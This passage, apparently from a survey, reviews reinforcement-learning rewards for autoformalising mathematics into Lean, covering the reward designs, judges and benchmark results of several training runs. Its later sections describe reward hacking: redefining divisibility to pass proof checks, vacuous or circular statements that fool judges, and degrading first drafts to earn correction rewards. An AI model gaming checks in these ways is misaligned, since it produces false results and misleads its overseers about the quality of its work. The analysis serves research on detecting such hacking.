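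It is difficult to decide how much reward a nearly correct statement should get. The judge gave 0.5 to the version of the 1962 Putnam problem that says "at least one" instead of "exactly one", although this error makes the theorem false. If the group contained nothing better, training would reinforce this version. The judge also flagged the statement for combining closure under addition and closure under multiplication in one hypothesis, which does not change the meaning.

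### Making sure that some candidates succeed

Besides giving partial credit, a trainer can address groups without a signal by improving the policy before reinforcement learning starts, or by choosing problems on which the policy sometimes succeeds.

A supervised warm-up makes successes more common. Before Huang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct a short warm-up, the model passed both checks on only 0.1% of its attempts at textbook problems, so about one in 250 groups of four attempts would contain a success. After the warm-up and training with the conjunctive reward, it reached 31.81% on ProofNet.

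Su and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to measure the effect of a warm-up. The table shows the share of single attempts that compiled and received a judge score of at least 0.7. The supervised stage used 20,000 pairs, and the reinforcement learning stage used about 16,000 problems.

| Training | Gaokao-Formal | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 3.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 28.1% | 11.9% |
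| Supervised only | 41.0% | 14.3% |
| Both, with different problems | 51.4% | 23.6% |
| Both, with the same problems | 40.6% | 14.7% |

Reinforcement learning worked much better after a supervised warm-up, but only when it used new problems. It added almost nothing when it reused the warm-up problems. Su and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to formalise those problems, so it had little left to learn from the reward. They caution that the run without a warm-up may have stopped too early, because its reward was still rising.

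Filtering the problems in advance takes less compute than scoring useless groups throughout training. Yu and colleagues' filter removes problems whose attempts all receive the same score. Because Mathesis's reward was additive, a problem with no faithful attempts could still pass this filter if some attempts compiled and others did not. A filter based on the conjunctive reward would have removed it.

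Pu and colleagues filtered about 20,000 problems that their data-building system had failed to translate in up to three rounds, keeping 3,000 that were difficult but within reach of their fine-tuned model. They also removed problems whose wording allowed several reasonable translations, because a yes-or-no judge could reject a legitimate reading.

A filter applied before training goes out of date as the policy improves and starts to solve some problems every time. Pu and colleagues therefore also used dynamic sampling, which checks groups during training and keeps only those with at least one success and one failure. The method normally draws more problems until the batch is full. This takes extra computation, because Lean and the judge must score the discarded groups too. If 15% of groups are usable, they must score between six and seven groups for each one kept.

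Larger groups also help. With a success rate of 4.04%, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures rises from 15% with four candidates to 44% with 14, the group size in Mathesis. Of these methods, only the warm-up helps with a problem that the policy never solves.

### Results of the main training runs

No published experiment appears to compare the conjunctive and additive rewards using the same starting model and training problems. Fang and colleagues compared single signals with a weighted sum but did not test a conjunctive version. The main runs differ in their starting models, problems and judges as well as their rewards, so their results cannot show which form of reward is better.

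FormaRL was a small run that scored about 10,300 statements, from three passes over 859 problems with four candidates each. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder's single-attempt pass rate from 4.04% to 26.15% on ProofNet and from 22.54% to 57.58% on miniF2F, where supervised training on 25,200 pairs produced 56.35%. On uproof, which was not part of the training problems, the reinforcement-learning model produced at least one passing statement in 16 attempts for 33.6% of problems, compared with 21.2% for the supervised model.

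Huang and colleagues also applied the method to RAutoformalizer, which had already had supervised training on 243,000 pairs. Its single-attempt rate on uproof rose from 6.2% to 11.9%, but its rate with 16 attempts rose only from 24.4% to 25.7%. Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on problems it could already translate occasionally, but did not enable it to translate many new ones.

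Mathesis's first stage was larger, with about 32,000 problems and 14 candidates for each. The table shows single-attempt results before and after this stage. The first figure is the share of statements that compiled, and the second is the share that also satisfied LeanScorer.

| Benchmark | Kimina-Autoformalizer (before) | Mathesis, first stage (after) |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 83% / 61% | 92% / 69% |
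| Gaokao-Formal | 50% / 21% | 88% / 45% |
| Putnam problems | 7% / 2% | 31% / 9% |

The additive reward did not cause a collapse into empty statements, although Yu and colleagues report that Mathesis, like Kimina, sometimes wrote theorems whose conclusion was `True`. Much of the improvement came from statements compiling more often. Among statements that compiled, the share that LeanScorer accepted rose from 42% to 51% on Gaokao-Formal but barely changed on the other two benchmarks. Statements that compiled but failed LeanScorer rose from 29% to 43% of all attempts on Gaokao-Formal. A reward that gives credit for compiling could produce this pattern, but so can a conjunctive reward. FormaRL, which uses a conjunctive reward, raised the share of such statements on uproof from 1.3% to 9.0%.

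Later tests by other teams found a much smaller gap between Kimina and Mathesis. When Su and colleagues ran both on Gaokao-Formal with the developers' recommended settings, 84% of each model's statements compiled, and 44.6% of Kimina's and 49.8% of Mathesis's also passed the judge's check. Mathesis therefore led by 5 points, compared with 24 in the test by Yu and colleagues. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because Yu and colleagues prompted the two models differently, and only 50% of Kimina's statements compiled in their test.

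Pu and colleagues compared Kimina with the final version of Mathesis, which had also learned from a prover. Kimina produced at least one passing statement in eight attempts for 34.4% of problems, and Mathesis for 35.0%, averaged over six benchmarks. Mathesis did slightly better on competition problems but worse on the two hardest algebra sets. Allowing eight attempts can hide an improvement in single-attempt reliability. Mathesis's training data also included problems from the Gaokao, the exam from which Gaokao-Formal is drawn, so its gains may be concentrated on similar problems.

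MathForm is the most recent of these runs, and its warm-up used about 367,000 translation pairs. Reinforcement learning with the conjunctive reward then raised the average pass rate from 66.5% to 72.4% on the same six benchmarks, again with eight attempts. The compile rate rose less, from 84.4% to 88.1%, so the gap between the two rates narrowed. The largest gain was on the hardest algebra set, from 25% to 37%. On CombiBench, however, the compile rate rose by 10 points and the pass rate by only 4.

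The runs also differ in their use of a KL penalty. FormaRL trained without one, and MathForm's objective has none, whereas Mathesis used a coefficient of 0.04. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* finds the penalty important for preventing the policy's outputs from collapsing. Its best model, trained with a combined reward, produced statements that compiled on 26.0% of single attempts, up from 17.3%, but improved only modestly in equivalence to reference statements.

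In ReLean, Fang and colleagues tried the compile signal alone, with a KL penalty. The compile rate on *Lean Workbook* rose from 15.9% to 19.3%, and the share of statements that also passed the meaning check rose slightly. FormaRL's policy, trained on the compile check alone without a penalty, collapsed into `False`. The penalty may have prevented a similar collapse in ReLean, but ReLean also used a different algorithm and a learned, less accurate compile signal, which may have been harder to exploit.

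## Rewarding critique and revision within an answer

The rewards described so far score one finished statement. Some formalisers write a draft, criticise it and revise it before they submit anything. ReForm, which Chen and colleagues built from Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, does all of this in a single answer:

1. The model drafts a Lean statement.
2. It writes a critique that compares the draft with the original problem and ends in "Correct" or "Incorrect".
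3. After "Incorrect", it writes and criticises a new draft, with the earlier drafts and critiques still in its context.
4. After "Correct", it outputs the latest draft as its final statement.

In one example, the problem is to find the *x* that minimises *x*² − 14*x* + 3, with the answer given as 7. The first draft states that the expression at 7 is at most its value at any real *x*. The model marks this draft as incorrect, mainly because it does not identify 7 as the minimiser, although that inequality is what being a minimiser means. A more reasonable objection in the critique is that the draft does not rule out other minimisers. The second draft adds uniqueness, and the model approves it. The verdict on the first draft is defensible but part of the reasoning is wrong, which shows why critiques are hard to score.

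If the reward depends only on the final statement, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Training then reinforces a careless critique whenever the final statement passes, and discourages an accurate one whenever the model fails to fix the fault it found. Chen and colleagues argue that the critiques can then become superficial or invented.

### A reward for each critique

ReForm's final statement receives a conjunctive task reward, with CriticLean-14B as the judge. Each critique receives 1 if a second judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rates it accurate, and 0 otherwise. The prompt gives this second judge the problem, the draft and the critique, and instructs it to check whether the critique's verdict is right and its reasoning sufficient, so a critique that approves a faulty draft or rejects a good one should receive 0.

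The training algorithm combines these rewards into a return for each round, working backwards from the end of the answer:

$$G_t = \mathrm{clip}(r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1},\ r_{\min},\ r_{\max}).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the critique in round *t*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Clipping keeps each return between 0 and 1, the range of a single reward. The final statement comes after the last round, and its return is the task reward.

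Chen and colleagues do not state their value of γ, so take 0.9 as an illustration. Suppose one answer has two rounds and succeeds. The first draft is faulty and the critique correctly rejects it. The second draft is faithful, the critique correctly approves it, and the final statement passes. The returns are

$$G_3 = 1,\quad G_2 = \mathrm{clip}(1 + 0.9 \times 1) = 1,\quad G_1 = \mathrm{clip}(1 + 0.9 \times 1) = 1.$$

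Another answer starts in the same way, but its second draft is still faulty, the critique wrongly approves it, and the final statement fails:

$$G_3 = 0,\quad G_2 = \mathrm{clip}(0 + 0.9 \times 0) = 0,\quad G_1 = \mathrm{clip}(1 + 0.9 \times 0) = 1.$$

The algorithm then computes advantages as GRPO does, but it pools the returns from all rounds of all answers to a problem. If these two answers were the whole group, every return of 1 would give an advantage of 0.71 and every return of 0 an advantage of −1.41. The opening rounds of the failed and successful answers would therefore get the same reinforcement.

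### Paying for a poor draft

A round's advantage applies to both its draft and its critique. With rewards between 0 and 1, an accurate critique brings the round's return to the maximum whatever happens later. A poor draft with a correct diagnosis therefore gets the same return as a faithful draft with a correct approval. If blatant errors are easier to diagnose than subtle ones, the policy could gain by making blatant errors in its early drafts. This is an inference from the formula; Chen and colleagues do not report it.

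The policy still has a reason to end with a good statement, because the final statement has its own return. Clipping also removes a stronger incentive to start badly. Without clipping, and again with γ = 0.9, the first round of the successful two-round answer would have a return of 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. An answer that got the statement right at once and correctly approved it would have a first-round return of only 1.9. Clipping makes these two first-round returns equal, so the model no longer earns extra reward for mistakes it later repairs.

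Chen and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning, the share of benchmark answers with only one round fell from 86.3% to 70.6%, while the share with two rose from 12.0% to 25.7%. A few answers had four or five rounds, although the supervised examples never had more than three. They conclude that the model learned to recognise when revision helps. Worse first drafts could also explain the extra rounds, although the final statements improved overall. Comparing the accuracy of first drafts before and after reinforcement learning would test this directly, but the paper does not report it.

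The same exploit appeared in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which describes training models to answer, face a challenge and answer again, with a reward for correcting a flawed first answer. The model degraded its first answer to leave something to correct, so the researchers made first-answer accuracy a required check. That accuracy did not fall in their reported runs. The same check would be easy to apply to ReForm, since each draft is a complete Lean statement that the existing judge can score.

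Other ways of rewarding critiques change this incentive. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) asks a model to reflect only after a failed attempt. If the next attempt succeeds, it rewards only the tokens of the reflection. The failed draft earns nothing, but neither does an accurate diagnosis if the repair fails, and the method does not train the model to get the first attempt right. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) rewards a critique whose verdict on the final answer matches whether the answer is correct. That works when a program can check the answer. In autoformalisation, the "true" verdict would usually come from a judge, and matching it would not show that the reasoning was sound.

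### What the critique reward added

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of problems for which the final statement compiled and Qwen3-235B-A22B judged it faithful.

| Version | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.7% | 65.6% | 57.3% | 46.7% |
| No critique rewards | 87.7% | 65.6% | 52.1% | 40.0% |
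| No clipping | 84.0% | 59.6% | 48.9% | 26.7% |
| No reinforcement learning | 85.2% | 62.3% | 49.4% | 30.0% |
| One-pass training | 82.7% | 59.1% | 40.8% | 16.7% |

On PutnamBench, the full method beat one-pass training by 16.5 points. Supervised training on examples of drafting and revising accounted for more than half of that gain. Reinforcement learning with only the task reward added 2.7 points, and the critique rewards added another 5.2. The evidence for rewarding critiques comes mainly from this benchmark. The critique rewards made no difference on miniF2F or ProofNet, and the gain on AIME 2025 was two problems out of 30.

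Removing the clipping did more harm, making scores on all four benchmarks slightly worse than with no reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The extra reward for repaired mistakes may also have contributed, because unclipped returns grow with the number of accurately criticised rounds.

The average answer grew from 2,300 to 4,800 tokens over 400 training steps, though nothing in the reward depends directly on length. The reported distributions imply that the average number of rounds per answer rose by only 16%, from about 1.15 before reinforcement learning to 1.34 after it. The comparison is inexact because the round counts come from the benchmarks and the lengths from training, but most of the growth in length must have come from longer rounds. This may be because the model checked its work more thoroughly or because the judge gave longer critiques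 higher scores.

The evaluation is not independent of the training. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored the critiques, and a version of the same model generated the 447,508 supervised examples. A policy that learns to criticise as Qwen would may submit more statements that Qwen accepts, including incorrect ones. This could account for part of the 5.2 points. Chen and colleagues also scored the main results with CriticLean-14B and found a similar advantage over other formalisers, but CriticLean had supplied the task reward. The human review of ReForm's output is better evidence, though it did not cover PutnamBench.

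### The checks as tools

A formaliser can also get its criticism from outside. ATF-32B, the formaliser from Guo and colleagues that consults a pair of judges as it writes, has a second tool that runs Lean and returns the error messages. The model may consult the judges only about a statement that compiles, and it finishes when a statement passes both checks. Training had three stages:

1. **Cold start.** Claude 4 Sonnet wrote examples of formalising with the tools, and Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 24,000 of them. They deliberately included more examples with several revisions. The training loss ignored the tools' replies, so that the model would not learn to invent them.
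2. **Expert iteration.** The model attempted the remaining problems. Successful attempts with fewer than eight revisions joined the training set, and the researchers retrained the original model on the enlarged set. They repeated this with the problems that were still unsolved.
3. **Preference for fewer revisions.** Guo and colleagues used DPO on about 10,000 pairs of attempts at the same problem. The preferred attempt had at least three fewer revisions than the other. This stage was meant to stop the model from repeating the same error without fixing it.

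They chose DPO over GRPO because the model rarely failed by then, leaving few unsuccessful attempts to learn from. On CombiBench, the judges accepted 42.4% of answers after the cold start, 63.9% after expert iteration and 65.4% after DPO.

The preference for fewer revisions works against the incentive in ReForm's formula, because a poor first draft usually requires a revision. But the preference is based on how soon the tools approve a draft, so a model can satisfy it by writing better drafts or by writing drafts with errors that the judges tend to miss.

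After all three training stages, the share of answers the judges accepted depended heavily on which tools the model had, as the table shows.

| Tools | FormalMATH-Lite | ProverBench | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 60.9% | 23.7% |
| Compile check | 81.1% | 75.7% | 41.7% |
| Compile check and judges | 94.5% | 89.8% | 65.4% |

On CombiBench, access to the judges raised the score by 23.7 points without changing the compile rate. Since the same judges produced the scores, the gain combines real corrections with statements that satisfied the judges without being correct. Guo and colleagues did not have experts review the version with only the compile check, so the two effects cannot be separated.

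### The same tools in a larger model

In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan gave the same kind of tools to a model with 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of which are active at a time. The model writes statements, breaks proofs into lemmas and proves them. The consistency check uses the same two judges as ATF-32B. ATF-32B also supplied formal statements for the early training data.

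To build that data, the team sampled several statements per problem without tools and kept those that passed both checks. If none did, the model used the tools' feedback to revise the attempt with the fewest errors until it passed. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a modified version of GRPO without a KL penalty. They describe the reward as based on outcomes but give no formula for statements. The rules for selecting data suggest that a statement earns the reward only if it passes both checks.

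One printed example shows the tools working well. The problem is to show that a father can give ten identical balls to six sons in 126 ways if each son gets at least one. The model's first statement compiles, but it counts functions from a set of six elements that take ten different values. No such function exists, so the count is 0 and the theorem is false. The judges point out this impossible condition. The second version counts number sequences over an infinite type, and Lean rejects it. The third limits each son's share to between 0 and 10, requires it to be at least 1 and fixes the total at 10. It passes both checks and is faithful.

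An example written without tools is less reassuring. In a club of 100 women, each has had tea with exactly 56 others, and the 50 board members have all had tea with one another. The task is to prove that the club splits into two groups in which everyone has had tea with everyone else. The Lean version gives each woman a list of 56 tea partners but does not require that if *a* is on *b*'s list, *b* is on *a*'s, so the statement is false. Suppose each woman outside the board lists all 50 board members and only 6 women outside it. Any split puts at least 25 of these non-board women in one group, where each would need at least 24 of the others on her list. Statements written without tools had to pass both checks to enter the training data, so if this example comes from that data, the judges missed the error.

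With eight attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one accepted statement rose from 83.0% without tools to 97.0% with them on CombiBench, from 87.1% to 97.9% on ProofNet, and from 89.9% to 98.1% on PutnamBench. Without tools, the model scored below Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 92.0%, 90.9% and 93.5%. These scores came from the same judges that the model could consult, and the team reports no expert review of the statements.

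The team did find reward hacking in proofs. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the pass rate on training problems jumped. The original checks compared the final theorem with its target but let the model change the surrounding Lean code. The model could, for example, redefine divisibility so that every number divides every other, and then prove a theorem about divisibility whose wording was unchanged. Of 1,024 proofs from step 100, 97.6% passed the original checks, but only 27.9% passed a new program that looks for such tricks. After the team added this program to the reward and resumed training from step 80, 48.7% of proofs passed it at step 96.

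A program could close these loopholes because the statements to be proved were fixed. A formaliser that can write its own definitions could use the same trick to change what its statement means. The statement would still compile, so the judge would have to read the surrounding code to catch the change.

### When the policy can query its judge

If the policy can query the judge while it works, it can keep revising until a statement passes, which gives the judge more chances to accept an unfaithful one. At the two judges' false-acceptance rate of 5.8% on planted errors, at least one of eight unfaithful drafts would pass 38% of the time, if errors are independent across drafts.

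Late approvals are also less reliable than early ones. Across the benchmarks, the judges accepted 69.5% of ATF-32B's first attempts but only 8.8% of its eighth attempts. If they approve 5.8% of unfaithful statements at every stage and accept every faithful one, fewer than 3% of first-attempt approvals are mistaken, compared with more than 60% of eighth-attempt approvals. The actual rates must differ, since the judges seem to miss far more errors in combinatorics, but the share of mistaken approvals should still rise as faithful statements become rarer. Guo and colleagues found that allowing more revisions kept raising the measured score, and that with 32 parallel answers, every CombiBench problem had at least one that passed. Some of that improvement probably comes from mistaken approvals.

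LongCat's model used the judge's explanation to identify an impossible condition and repair the statement. But such explanations can also show a policy which details the judge looks at, which can help it win approval without fixing the statement. Expert iteration reinforces both kinds of revision because it keeps every answer that ends in approval, whether or not the approval was right.

Querying the judge can also weaken the reward as a training signal. If a policy submits only statements that its judge has already accepted, and the same judge then scores them, nearly every submission earns 1. GRPO then learns mostly from the difference between answers that obtained approval and answers that ran out of attempts, so the score measures how well the policy obtains approval. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026), which improves formal proofs using feedback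 from language-model judges, examines a related problem, whether using the same judges for feedback and evaluation inflates the results.

### Revision without access to the judge of meaning

In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a 119-billion-parameter model to formalise theorems together with their proofs. During an attempt, the model can call Lean over many turns and use its error messages to revise its work. Only the final file earns a reward, with no separate reward for critiques or intermediate drafts. To score meaning, an extended version of BEq+ compares the theorem with a reference. The model has access to neither the check nor the reference.

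The reward is graded, so unsuccessful attempts can earn different rewards. An attempt whose file does not compile earns 0.05, and an attempt that produces no file earns 0. The other rewards depend on the proof and on whether each theorem implies the other.

| Proof | Neither direction proved | One direction | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1 |

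The last entry depends on how close the proof's length is to the reference proof's. A faithful theorem with an incomplete proof receives 0.50, more than a complete proof of an unrelated theorem, as Jana and colleagues intended. But a complete proof of a theorem that matches the reference in only one direction receives 0.60. For example, a theorem whose conclusion is `True` follows from any reference and has a one-step proof. Unless the equivalence check excludes such cases, the formula would give this vacuous theorem a higher reward than a faithful one that the model cannot yet prove.

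The reported results do not suggest a collapse of this kind. On 771 research-level problems, the share for which at least one of four attempts gave a faithful theorem with a complete proof rose from 15.7% to 36.7%. The gain also reflects supervised training and an automated redesign of the software that manages the model's tool calls. With the redesigned software but no further training, the share was 22.6%. Two language models judged these results by comparing the output with the original text and, where one existed, a version in another formal language. Neither supplied the training reward, so this evaluation is more independent of training than those of ATF-32B and LongCat-Flash-Prover.

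## How judge errors turn into reward hacking

When the reward comes from a compile check and a semantic judge, training leads the policy to write more statements that pass both, whether or not they are faithful. The harm depends less on how often the judge is wrong than on whether the policy can learn to write more of the statements the judge misjudges.

### What the expected reward contains

Let *F* be the share of candidates that compile and are faithful, and *U* the share that compile but are unfaithful. If the judge has recall *r* and false-acceptance rate *a*, the expected value of the conjunctive reward is

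$$\mathbb{E}[R] = F\,r + U\,a.$$

Training can raise this number by making faithful statements more common. It can also raise it by turning attempts that don't compile into unfaithful statements that do, or by replacing unfaithful statements that the judge catches with ones it misses, which increases *a*. Only more faithful statements are an improvement. (The policy could also raise *r* by writing faithful statements in a style the judge recognises, which does little harm.)

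The choice of judge strongly affects how much reward goes to unfaithful statements. If one compiling candidate in ten is faithful, then at the ProofNet error rates that Huang and colleagues measured, about 57% of the candidates DeepSeek-V3 approves would be faithful, compared with about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B would also give the same candidates almost twice as much reward in total.

By the same formula, correcting an unfaithful statement raises its expected reward by *r* − *a*, or 0.70 with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. Replacing an attempt that doesn't compile with an ordinary unfaithful statement that compiles adds only 0.06. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gains are 0.58 and 0.20, so three changes of the second kind add slightly more reward than one correction. Under either judge, the largest gain comes from replacing an ordinary unfaithful statement with one that the judge always accepts. With DeepSeek-V3,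 this adds 0.94. A correction adds less because the judge rejects 23% of faithful statements.

Huang and colleagues trained the same starting model once with each judge. The table gives single-attempt results on uproof for both trained models, with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. The last column is an estimate of *F*, found by solving the formula with Qwen2.5-7B's error rates on ProofNet.

| Judge in training | Compiled | Compiled and accepted | Estimated faithful |
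|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 11.7% | 10.1% |

The policy trained with the weaker judge scored 2.1 points higher, but false acceptances could account for the whole difference. On this estimate, nearly all of its additional compiling statements were unfaithful. The estimate may be too favorable to that policy, because it assumes the judge's usual error rates even though the policy was trained against that judge. With 16 attempts per problem, the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3 scored higher, at 33.6% against 31.3%.

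### Wrong approvals on problems the policy cannot solve

GRPO gives a rare success more weight than a common one. If the judge accepts *k* of *G* candidates, each accepted candidate has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

In a group of eight, the normalized advantage is 2.65 for a single accepted candidate, 1 for each of four accepted candidates, and 0.38 for each of seven. Implementations that use the sample standard deviation give 2.47 for the single candidate. The larger value for a rare success is useful when the success is real, because the policy learns most from the one attempt that worked, but a candidate the judge accepts by mistake gets the same value.

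Judge errors can produce the most misleading updates on problems the policy cannot yet formalise. Suppose all eight of its candidates for such a problem compile but are unfaithful. A perfect judge would reject them all, and GRPO would make no update. If errors are independent, DeepSeek-V3 would approve at least one candidate in 41% of such groups, usually exactly one. When it approves exactly one, the update pushes the policy towards that candidate with an advantage of 2.65 and away from the other seven, including any that were closer to correct. On a problem the policy solves half the time, each correct approval has an advantage of only about 1.

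Qwen2.5-7B's specificity over eight attempts is only about 16%, so 84% of these groups would have at least one approval. But candidates for one problem often share a fault, so the judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. There is no update if the judge always misses the fault, because all eight candidates earn 1, or if it always catches the fault, because they all earn 0. Correlated errors within a group would therefore make misleading updates rarer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, lists the interaction between correlated errors and group size as unexplored.

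Dynamic sampling, which MathForm used to drop groups whose candidates all passed or all failed, can make the problem worse. When the policy can't formalise a problem, the filter discards the group if the judge correctly rejects every candidate, but keeps it if the judge approves some of them by mistake. Suppose the policy can't formalise half of the problems and formalises the other half correctly 50% of the time. With groups of eight and DeepSeek-V3's error rates, about 30% of the groups that survive the filter would come from problems the policy can't formalise. MathForm reduced this risk by first selecting problems within its model's reach.

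### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

Despite this amplification, training can tolerate a surprisingly high error rate if the errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO with a checker that wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects at fixed rates. In their model, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of an incorrect one by

$$\frac{r - a}{\sigma},$$

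where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. While recall is higher than the false-acceptance rate, correct answers gain on average and wrong ones shrink towards nothing, only more slowly than with a perfect checker. If the two rates are equal, there is no direction to learn. If false acceptance is higher, the policy gets worse. Training runs on Python problems with artificial errors changed direction at the predicted point.

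By this standard, both of FormaRL's judges are good enough, since *r* − *a* on ProofNet is 0.70 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) also reports encouraging results. With 5% of correct programs rejected at random, the best average score on unit tests was 0.892 when the checker accepted 5% of wrong programs, 0.905 when it accepted 30%, and 0.878 when it accepted 50%. Each score is the peak of a single run, so small differences mean little, and any later decline would not show.

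A policy cannot learn to cause random errors, but a language-model judge's errors depend on the statement, so the judge is much more likely to accept some unfaithful statements than others. In the model's more general form, any kind of answer that gets more than the average reward becomes more common.

In an invented example, 10% of the compiling candidates are faithful, and DeepSeek-V3 accepts 76.8% of them, its measured recall on ProofNet. Another 1% have a fault that the judge nearly always misses, and it accepts 95% of these. The other 89% have ordinary faults, and it accepts 5.5% of these. In a test on the unfaithful candidates, the judge would have a false-acceptance rate of 6.5%, the same as its measured rate on planted errors. In each round, the share of each kind of candidate grows in proportion to how often the judge accepts it, which simplifies GRPO's updates but keeps their direction.

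| Round | Faithful | Fault the judge misses | Ordinary faults | Average reward | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.14 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 57% | 7% | 36% | 0.52 | 20% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% | 0.3% | 0.80 | 93% |
| 10 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 0.85 | 95% |
| 20 | 13% | 87% | 0% | 0.93 | 95% |

The average reward rises throughout, while the share of faithful statements rises to 84% and then falls almost to its starting value. The judge is the same in every round, but its false-acceptance rate rises because the policy stops making the errors the judge detects.

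Whether the missed fault overtakes faithful statements depends on the judge's recall, the share of faithful statements it accepts. The judge accepts the fault 95% of the time, so the fault could not overtake faithful statements if the judge accepted all of them. With a recall of 76.8%, any fault that the judge accepts more often than that eventually becomes more common than faithful statements. A fault with a lower acceptance rate can still grow early on, and it can take over on problems for which the policy never writes a faithful statement. A strict judge can therefore be unsafe if it rejects faithful statements.

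Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced such effects in real training runs. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task in which a program can check every answer, and built particular errors into the checker. One version wrongly accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50, it accepted nearly all of the policy's wrong answers. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the policy had little to learn from, and its accuracy stalled below that of a model trained with a correct checker. This version is probably the closest parallel to a semantic judge that overlooks small differences in a condition.

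Other versions accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was a polite opening, the policy added it to mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word was the name of a programming language, the policy began to write imitation code with an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Gupta and Joshi note that the policy did not exploit a word that worked only half the time. Egashira and colleagues also found a pair of checkers in which the one with the higher error rate did less harm. The checker with errors on only one side of the correct answer led to collapse, while the one with the same errors on both sides led only to a plateau.

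When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the policy stopped using that format and eventually reached about the same accuracy as with a correct checker. Similarly, a semantic judge that penalizes one way of writing a faithful statement may slow training but reduce faithfulness only a little, provided the policy can write the statement another way.

A judge's error rate can change even without this kind of selection, because a better model makes errors that are harder to see. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without access to the correct answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. The experiment compared different models, not one model at different stages of training.

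A judge's overall accuracy also doesn't reliably predict whether it will improve a policy. In another study from the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. None of the seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested on expert-labelled formal statements reached 92%. CriticLean-14B was 79.1% accurate, yet ReForm improved when CriticLean supplied its task reward, though a different judge measured that improvement.

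### Circular and empty statements

The clearest examples of statements that could exploit a judge come from Mathesis and from Kimina-Autoformalizer, the model it started from. Consider the exam problem about the arithmetic sequence, which gives the relation 2*Sₙ*/*n* + *n* = 2*aₙ* + 1, where *Sₙ* is the sum of the first *n* terms. With its names changed, one of Kimina's translations reads:

```lean
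theorem sequence_is_arithmetic (u : ℕ → ℝ)
    (hu : ∃ c, ∀ k, u (k + 1) = u k + c)
    (hsum : ∀ k : ℕ,
      2 * (∑ i ∈ Finset.range k, u i) / k + k = 2 * u k + 1) :
    ∃ c, ∀ k, u (k + 1) = u k + c := by sorry
```

The hypothesis `hu` is identical to the conclusion. Yu and colleagues print this example to illustrate circularity, but `hu` also contradicts the hypothesis `hsum`. The sequence starts at index 0, and Lean defines division by zero as zero, so `hsum` forces the first three terms to be −1/2, −1/2 and 0, which do not rise by a constant step. Without `hu`, the theorem would be false.

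A judge that checks for each part of the original problem in the Lean code will find all of them here. To reject the statement, it has to detect something extra. Some of the statements that end in `True` passed LeanScorer in the same way.

Both faults are more dangerous than an ordinary mistranslation because they work for any theorem. A policy could add the goal to the hypotheses of every problem, whereas a wrong summation range helps only with problems that contain a sum. Mathesis wrote `True` endings only occasionally, and there is no evidence that it used either fault this widely.

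### Inherited errors and reinforced errors

An unfaithful statement from a trained model is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, since the model may have written such statements before reinforcement learning. Kimina's circular translation predates Mathesis, and Kimina also wrote statements ending in `True`. Yu and colleagues do not report how often either fault occurred before and after training, so it is unknown whether the reward made them more common. The training changed only a small set of added parameters and used a KL penalty, both of which limit how much it could strengthen a habit.

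Training may also have encouraged errors that appear before reinforcement learning. Kimina's developers trained it by expert iteration, as Guo and colleagues did with ATF-32B. If the filter used for Kimina missed circular statements, expert iteration could have made them more common there too.

Reinforcement learning can also amplify inherited errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from another model's answers, 1.2% of which contained a hack. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models trained without these examples, two learned to hack, but their performance stalled instead of collapsing. A few circular statements among a formaliser's supervised examples could have the same effect as the hacked answers.

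Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to tell the two apart. They compare the outputs of a model before and after reinforcement learning on the same inputs and select the cases where the reward went up. Their newly rewarded failure rate is the share of these cases in which the new output is a hack:

$$P\big(\text{hack} \mid r(y_{\text{after}}) > r(y_{\text{before}})\big).$$

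The researchers tested this on models of 2 to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images and should refuse unsafe ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. A stronger model classified 42.6% of the smallest model's outputs as hacks, and the share was higher still among outputs whose reward had gone up. This suggests that training encouraged the hacks rather than merely leaving old failures in place.

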